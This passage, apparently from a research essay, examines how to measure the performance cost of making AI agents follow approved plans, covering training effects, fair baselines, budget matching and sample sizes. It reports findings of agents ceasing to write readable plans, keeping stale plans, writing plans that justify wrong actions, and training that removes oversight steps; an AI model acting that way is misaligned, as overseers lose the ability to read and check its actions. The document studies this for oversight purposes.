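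This experiment directly tests whether an executor carries out a given step, but the sample is tiny and biased against the baseline. It consists of 23 screens on which the baseline had already failed, with no matching set on which the second model had failed. The baseline took 13 correct actions on its second try, so many of its failures did not recur consistently. The 23 screens came from the openings of 1,543 recorded episodes, so this particular failure may be rare.

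The gain may not come from teaching consistency itself. A third model learned to prefer the correct action whenever it had chosen a wrong one, whether or not its stated step was right, and scored 22 out of 23.

The wider results are less dramatic. In a test on 8,444 screens, the share of actions that matched the stated step rose from 83.7% for the baseline to 89.7% for the consistency-trained model. These percentages exclude replies the software couldn't judge, and the consistency-trained model produced more than twice as many of those as the baseline. Counting all screens, the share rose only from 81.5% to 83.4%. The consistency-trained model also solved 80 of 116 interactive phone tasks, compared with 70 for the baseline, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

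### Would rewarding results alone keep adherence?

If following a plan helps an agent succeed, rewarding success alone might teach it to follow plans. Adherence rose slightly in both of the studies that tracked it under such a reward.

Paglieri and colleagues used a model judge to check whether the agent completed each plan within 15 steps. The share of plans completed rose from 16% after imitation to 20% after PPO, which rewarded progress in the game rather than adherence. The share of new plans made for a good reason, such as a sudden threat, rose from 35% to 41%. Most plans were still unfinished after 15 steps, although some may have needed longer.

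Lu and colleagues measured the executor's adherence separately from its final success throughout training, which had three stages:

| Stage | Passes through the data | Rewards, besides correct formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Adherence and results |
| 2 | 2 | Plan quality and results |
| 3 | 1 | Results |

With Llama-3.1-8B, adherence rose markedly in the first stage, then grew slightly after the direct reward for it ended. Final success rose throughout.

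This evidence is weaker than it seems. The plan-quality score in the second stage depended partly on whether the executor's actions matched the plan, so it still rewarded adherence indirectly. Only the last stage tested a reward for results alone. By then, the model was also writing its own plans and revising them after every action, so it could score well by planning whatever it was going to do anyway, which it could not do with a plan that someone else had approved.

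Lu and colleagues also skipped the first stage and gave the other two more training to make up for it. Average success fell from 69.6 to 66.7. They attribute the drop to weaker plan-following but give no adherence score for that version, so it is unclear whether the model learned to follow plans without a direct reward.

Other results suggest that adherence can fade. When Paglieri and colleagues charged the agent a small penalty for each token of planning, it planned less and less, while its score hardly changed. They think it had absorbed the planning into its ordinary choice of actions. This is efficient but leaves an overseer with no plan to read. In another run, with less pressure to stay close to the model's original behaviour, the agent ended up writing one plan at the start of the game and never updating it.

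Developers who want higher scores may even train agents to adhere less to plans. Peng and colleagues' training method slightly penalizes the agent for every step on which it keeps its current subgoal, to stop it from keeping one subgoal for a whole game. The best setting raised success from 76.6% to 95.3%.

Cai and colleagues describe a further problem with results-only rewards, which usually give one score to the whole reply. If the model states the right step but taps the wrong button, training makes the correct plan less likely along with the wrong tap. If it states the wrong step but taps the right button, training reinforces the mismatch. Their method avoids the first problem by exempting a correct plan from the penalty. They also warn against simply rewarding agreement between plan and action, because a model can learn to write plans that justify its wrong actions.

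Rewarding results can be expected to preserve adherence only where adherence improves the measured results. Overseers may also want steps that don't affect the score, such as a closing summary of the changes or a check that almost never finds a problem. Training for results does nothing to preserve these steps and may remove them if they use up budget. A developer who needs them should reward them directly and measure adherence again after each round of training.

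### Equal training for both sides

None of these four studies tested the same trained executor with both an advisory plan and an enforced one, so none of their results measures an adherence cost. Peng and colleagues tested each trained copy only in the format it was trained on, so their after-training comparisons change the executor as well as the plan. All four studies trained models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect of such training on the largest models is also unknown.

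A fair experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the same number of runs and the same reward for results. One copy would practise with advisory plans and the other with enforced plans. The researchers would then test both copies, and the original model, under both arrangements on new tasks. In an invented example, the results could be:

| Executor | Advisory | Enforced | Adherence cost |
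|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 35% | 10 |
| Trained with advisory plans | 62% | 50% | 12 |
| Trained with enforced plans | 56% | 60% | −4 |

The adherence cost is 10 points before training. After training, it is 12 points or −4, depending on whether the executor practised with advisory or enforced plans. When each copy is tested under the arrangement it was trained on, the advisory-trained copy solves 62% of tasks and the enforced-trained copy solves 60%. This 2-point gap is the best estimate of what a developer would give up by building an agent for enforced plans, but it isn't an adherence cost because it compares two different executors.

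Equal training should include equal effort on tuning. Peng and colleagues tried six settings of their penalty for keeping a subgoal. Tuning only one side of a comparison this carefully could create a gap of many points.

A company that buys a finished model and can't retrain it should use the first row of the table. If enforcing its plans loses 10 points now, the possibility of better training doesn't reduce that loss. But that figure applies only to the current version of the model, so the company should measure it again after each update. It can also easily check whether unfamiliarity contributes to the loss, by counting malformed replies and by rewriting the plan in a format that the model already handles well.

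The same 10-point gap would be a poor argument against requiring future agents to follow approved plans, because developers can train future models under that rule before releasing them. A developer or regulator considering the requirement should use the 2-point gap.

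## Choosing a fair free-acting baseline

A plan-bound system can seem to lose or gain performance depending on which free agent it is compared with, even when nobody retrains a model. In the earlier invented grid of planners and executors, a weak model solved 55% of tasks when software made it follow a strong model's plan. The table compares that system with five baselines. The first four success rates come from the grid, and the fifth is for a hypothetical, well-tuned agent built around the strong model.

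| Free-acting baseline | Success | Raw gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same executor, same plan as advice | 57% | 2 | Effect of binding the executor to the plan |
| Same executor, no plan | 40% | −15 | Effect of the whole arrangement |
| Same executor, own plan as advice | 41% | −14 | Effect of replacing its own plan with a binding one from outside |
| Planner acting alone | 70% | 15 | Loss from giving the work to a cheaper, plan-bound executor |
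| Best free system the team could deploy | 78% | 23 | What the team gives up by requiring approved plans |

All five gaps are correct, but reporting only the second would make the plan look like a 15-point gain, and reporting only the last would make it look like a 23-point loss.

### The case for and against each baseline

Giving the same executor the same plan as advice changes only how strictly the plan is enforced, so comparing against this baseline measures the adherence cost. However, the result depends on how the executor treats advice. If it voluntarily follows nearly the whole plan, enforcement changes little, and the measured cost will be close to zero even if the plan does a lot of harm. The wording of the advice also affects the result. PEAR and DCAS told their executors to follow the plan, which leaves less freedom than telling an executor that it may depart from the plan when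 it sees a better way. Researchers should therefore publish the exact wording.

The executor with no plan is the right baseline for a team deciding whether to introduce approved plans at all, because the performance gap includes both the help from planning and the harm from enforcement. However, this comparison can't separate these two effects. The baseline is also hard to set up, since many coding agents have a workflow in their built-in instructions. A team should keep those instructions in the baseline if the approved plan would replace them. A researcher measuring the effect of having any plan should delete them, then measure how much of the workflow the executor still follows.

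An executor with its own plan is a suitable baseline when an overseer is choosing between the agent's plan and an engineer's. Both runs have a plan, so the performance gap between them doesn't include the general benefits of planning. This baseline may be too low, because some models, perhaps including MiniMax-M2.7, write plans that lower their performance. A run with no plan would reveal this.

Letting the planner do the whole task is a poor baseline for adherence, because the comparison mostly measures the difference in ability between the planner and the model that follows its plans. It is still worth running, because a team that already pays for a strong model to write plans could also have it carry them out. The gap in success rate shows how much success the team gives up to save money.

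Comparing a plan-bound system with the best free-acting system comes closest to measuring the alignment tax of requiring approved plans. But the two will probably differ in model, tools, prompts and budget, so the plan requirement won't be the only cause of the performance gap. The baseline also goes out of date with each new model. A fair comparison would use the best plan-bound system that the same team could build with the same effort, not a first prototype.

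### More budget can look like a better method

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several models exchange messages before they answer, has a similar problem. These systems make many model calls, while their baselines often make only one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of these systems. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, which was 4.5 points higher than the 67.0% average for single runs. But a simple vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, averaged 74.7%, so the debate itself lost about 3 points.

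Five of the nine studies reported both a single-pass baseline and one that could draw several samples. In those five, multi-agent systems beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, and 53 of those advantages disappeared against the baseline with several samples. That share may not hold across the field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Most of the 53 advantages were also small enough to have been due to chance.

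Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require exactly equal budgets. For plans, it works like this:

- To show that a plan-bound system does better, compare it with a free agent that used at least as much of the budget.
- To show that it does worse, compare it with a free agent that used no more.

A researcher can run the free agent twice, with its resources capped slightly below what the plan-bound system uses in one run and slightly above in the other. A larger budget can't explain the result if the plan-bound system loses to the free agent under the lower cap or beats it under the higher one. If the plan-bound system scores between the two runs, the difference in resources could still explain the result.

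The rule helps assess the most striking result in Oota and colleagues' study, the high success rate of their search program. The program writes several plans, runs each one and has a model judge pick the best run. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the free agent three times per task and had the same judge choose among the runs. They also measured how often at least one of the three runs succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect judge would achieve.

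| Benchmark and model | Free, one attempt | Free, judge picks from three | Free, any of three | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
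| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the search program seems to improve Qwen3.6's score by 12 points over a free agent that gets one attempt, but not over one that gets three. The program ran an average of 3.8 plans per task, so the free agent matched it with fewer attempts. This is good evidence that the program did not improve performance on these tasks.

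The ALFWorld result for DeepSeek-V4 still holds with this control. The program scored 32 points higher than the free agent would have even if a perfect judge had picked the best of its three attempts. The program averaged slightly more attempts, 3.3, but that difference is too small to account for the gap.

The WebArena result is less clear. DeepSeek-V4's search program had four attempts while free acting had three, and the program's 13-point lead depends on the judge. At least one of the three free attempts succeeded on 59.4% of tasks, about as many as the program solved, but the judge did not always select a successful run. Perhaps runs that follow a plan are easier to assess. If so, part of the lead comes from better selection rather than better actions.

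The repeated free agent also had no plan, so these leads combine the effect of having plans with the effect of enforcing them. To isolate the effect of enforcement, the control should have been the advisory-plan agent, run several times with the same plans and judge.

### Attempts and steps

Giving one of two identical systems extra attempts can create a large gap between their scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues in one attempt and 52.9% in at least one of five. If a researcher scored this agent on one attempt when it acted freely and on the best of five when it followed a plan, the plan would seem to add 18.5 points even if it had no effect.

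The free-acting baseline should get as many attempts as the deployed agent will have. A coding agent can write five patches and discard four, provided there is a way to tell which one works, but an agent that sends emails or makes payments can't take back a failed first attempt, so only its success on a single attempt is relevant.

A limit on steps can distort the baseline just as much. Foerster and colleagues stopped their free agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude scored 37.7%, about 20 points below its published score with 50 steps, and they attribute the low score to the limit. The difference is larger than many reported effects of planning. Steps also differ between the two systems. A free agent's step is one screenshot and one action, while a plan-bound run executes a long program whose calls include checks as well as clicks.

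The plan-bound version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the free agent. If that figure describes a single attempt, five attempts used more than nine times as many tokens as one attempt by the free agent. Each extra token also costs more when the free agent is UI-TARS, a small open model, and the planner is a frontier model.

With one attempt each, free UI-TARS solved nine more tasks than the plan-bound system. Under the rule, this can count as evidence of a loss because the free agent also used fewer tokens, though the difference could easily be chance. The plan-bound system's higher total in three attempts can't count as a gain.

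### Choosing what to equalise

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools such as test suites. No experiment can equalise all six, so the researcher has to choose before seeing any results which ones to match.

The choice of limit can favour either method. Otani and colleagues limited both of their agents to 30 tool calls. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini read an average of 97,239 tokens per question when it chose one call at a time, with 91.2% accuracy. When it wrote a full plan, it read 21,144 tokens per question, with 90.1% accuracy. A limit of 30,000 tokens per question would have cut off many of the step-by-step runs, and the full plan might have seemed far better. A call limit is suitable for testing what each method can do, but a token limit is more suitable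 for a team with a fixed budget.

If the software that enforces a plan also runs the project's tests after every edit and shows the results to the executor, the plan-bound agent gets feedback that the free agent lacks. The free agent should therefore be able to run the same tests.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) requested the same number of thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash for single-agent and multi-agent systems, because the count that the model's interface reported was unreliable. That choice was reasonable, but the systems still wrote different amounts of text. With a requested budget of 100 tokens, a sequential multi-agent system answered 46% of questions correctly and wrote 527 visible words on average, while a single agent answered 33% correctly and wrote 138. With requests of 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent was slightly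 more accurate.

Money is often the most practical common unit. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that agent evaluations must control for cost, since researchers could otherwise top a leaderboard just by building extremely expensive agents. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost, measured in dollars rather than by a stand-in such as model size. Applying this to plan adherence means running the plan-bound and free-acting systems at several budgets and comparing their curves. If the curves cross, the plan-bound system may be better at 50 cents per task but worse at five dollars.

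### Do planning tokens count?

When an advisory run and an enforced run use the same saved plan, the resources used to write it are equal and cancel out in the comparison. Checks on the executor's actions, and attempts that the software refuses, should count against the enforced run's budget because they are part of the overhead of enforcement.

When the baseline has no plan, planning tokens should usually count toward the free agent's budget, because it could have spent them on the task. If a planner writes 20,000 tokens at five times the executor's price per token, the free agent should get up to 100,000 extra tokens. A standard plan, such as the four-phase plan for fixing bugs, is an exception because it needs writing only once, so its cost per bug is practically zero.

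Human time is easy to overlook. If an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing a plan, the agent following it gets help that the free agent doesn't. A fair comparison for a team would let the same engineer spend ten minutes reviewing the free agent's finished patch and send it back once. Few teams would merge an agent's patch without review, so a free agent with no reviewer may be an unrealistic baseline.

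Equal budgets still don't explain why one system outperforms another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents different clues to a puzzle and let them debate. They scored 18%, while a vote among agents that didn't communicate scored 1% with almost the same number of tokens. But when each message came from a different puzzle, the debaters scored 25%, which is also what random guessing would give. The improvement over voting evidently didn't come from the content of the messages. A similar test for plans would give the executor a plan of the same length from another task.

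### Tuning both sides

A free agent can also lose because nobody adapted the surrounding software to it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two agent programs on the same 500 issues. It solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. Sampling temperature also affected results. In the first program, another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A researcher who chose the worse program or setting for the free agent could miss a large loss from enforcement, or report a gain that isn't real.

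In many studies, the plan-bound system is new and gets most of the attention. Foerster and colleagues say that making theirs practical took about as much engineering as earlier frameworks for computer-using agents. Some of the resulting advice, such as how to recover from a failed click, could also have helped the free agents. Oota and colleagues froze the prompts for their planning programs before the final runs. This kept them from tuning those prompts to the final results, but it doesn't show that they had put as much work into the free agent's prompt.

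Otani and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept both prompts minimal, so the instructions differed mainly in whether to write the entire plan or one action at a time. This is a clean test of the planning method, but it may still favour full planning. They didn't use the models' native tool-calling feature, which can't handle a full plan but which a deployed step-by-step agent would normally use.

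*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, is a better example to follow for a deployment question. Its single-agent baseline is tuned, and the researchers chose the main equal-token comparison before they looked at the results. They matched token use on separate development cases, then reported how many tokens each system used on the 40 test cases. As a secondary check, they repeated the matching for the configuration that performed best.

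The plan-following and free-acting conditions should get the same number of prompt variants and the same hours of work, all on development tasks. The researcher should then discard the development scores. If six equally good prompts each get one run on 100 tasks, the highest-scoring one will typically score 3 or 4 points above its true success rate by luck.

### A complete study

The following design uses software repair, but it would work for other tasks with a reliable test of success. The researcher defines a pool of tasks, draws a random sample from it, and labels each task as predictable or unpredictable before any agent attempts it. This avoids selecting tasks based on earlier success. The researcher uses a separate sample for tuning and for setting the budget cap.

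Next, the researcher saves three plans for each task. A strong outside model reads the code and writes the first, which covers all four phases, and a person or another model checks it. The second is a flawed version of the first, with only the validation phase deleted. The executor writes the third. The researcher tests each plan in two arms, one that presents it as advice and one that enforces it, with the permitted revisions stated in advance.

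Those three plans give six arms. Four more help explain the results: the executor with no plan, the executor with no plan but a larger budget, the executor with the outside model's notes about the bug but no steps, and the outside model working alone. Every executor arm uses the same model, tools and surrounding software, apart from the enforcement.

| Subtract | From | What the difference isolates |
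|---|---|---|
| Outside plan, enforced | Same plan as advice | Adherence cost with a sound plan |
| Flawed plan, enforced | Same plan as advice | Adherence cost with a flawed plan |
| Own plan, enforced | Same plan as advice | Adherence cost with the executor's own plan |
| Flawed plan as advice | Outside plan as advice | Plan quality when the executor may depart |
| Flawed plan, enforced | Outside plan, enforced | Plan quality when it may not |
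| No plan | Own plan as advice | Having a plan |
| No plan | Notes only | Information from the outside model |
| Notes only | Outside plan as advice | Having steps as well as information |
| No plan | No plan, larger budget | Budget |
| No plan | Outside model alone | Capability |

The table has no row for task selection because it affects every arm. Researchers can examine its effect by repeating the main comparison separately for predictable and unpredictable tasks. Testing the effect of training history requires a second executor, trained equally to follow plans and to act freely.

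Each arm should run several times per task. With four runs, the outside model can write four plans for each task, so that one unusually good or bad plan doesn't decide the result. Each plan then goes to one advisory run and one enforced run. The researcher should mix the runs from all arms in random order, because a hosted model may change during the study.

Using the same random seed in two arms doesn't make their runs comparable step by step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, even at temperature zero. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and failed, while the other continued with "Let me check" and succeeded. Chance can therefore affect the two arms differently, even though they share tasks and plans.

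The main analysis compares arms as assigned and counts every run, including crashes and runs that hit the budget limit. Adherence, the share of the original plan's steps that each arm carried out, goes in a separate column to check that enforcement changed the executor's behaviour.

Ten arms allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance, so the researcher should name one as the main result before the study starts. For most overseers, that would be the comparison between an outside plan given as advice and the same plan enforced. A team deciding whether to require approved plans would add a comparison with the best free-acting system it could deploy for the same money.

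### How many tasks the study needs

When two arms attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to tell them apart. Only the others matter. Let *d* be the share of tasks on which the two arms get different results, and *g* the true difference in success. To have an 80% chance of detecting *g* at the usual 5% significance level, with one run per arm, the researcher needs about this many tasks:

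tasks = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² ÷ g²

| True difference | Arms differ on 10% of tasks | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 940 |

The middle column is realistic for coding agents. The repeated runs by Liu and colleagues imply that, with the plan unchanged, two runs of the same system get different results on about 13% of issues with GPT-5 mini and 28% with DeepSeek-R1. A researcher can measure this rate in advance by running the advisory arm twice on the development tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends estimating the local spread before treating a gain of 2 or 3 points as an improvement.

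Detecting a 3-point performance drop from plan adherence therefore takes about 1,740 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. With 500 tasks, a study would detect a true 3-point drop only about a third of the time. If it found no difference, the true difference could still be almost 4 points in either direction. Adding the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro would bring the total to 1,231, which is still too few even if none had faulty tests. If 30% of the tasks in a new pool had faulty tests, a study would need to draw about 2,490 to get 1,740 sound ones.

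Repeated runs can partly make up for having too few tasks. Suppose the arms differ on 20% of tasks, with four-fifths of those differences due to luck and the rest due to enforcement changing the chance of success. With 500 tasks, nine runs per arm would be enough to detect a 3-point drop in success rate. With fewer than about 340 tasks, no number of runs would be enough, because the effect of enforcement varies too much from task to task.

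Fewer runs are enough for a narrower claim. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a researcher needs to detect a difference on a fixed set of 500 tasks, and their method gives about four runs per arm for a 3-point difference. Because this treats the 500 tasks as the only ones of interest, the result would show that enforcement lowers the score on SWE-bench Verified but would not establish the same effect on a team's own bugs.

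Cost is a smaller obstacle than the supply of tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that running one agent through a benchmark once costs a few hundred dollars with recent frontier models. At $300 per 500 tasks, the main comparison would cost about $2,100 with 1,740 tasks and one run per arm, or $5,400 with 500 tasks and nine runs per arm. Adding tasks is therefore cheaper than adding runs, provided the new tasks cost little enough to write and check. The full design, with ten arms and four runs on 500 tasks, would cost around $12,000.

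Testing whether enforcement does more harm with a flawed plan than with a sound one requires comparing two adherence costs, each with its own noise. Detecting a 3-point difference between them takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting a single 3-point cost. The researcher can reduce the number of tasks needed by making the flawed plan bad enough to produce a large difference.
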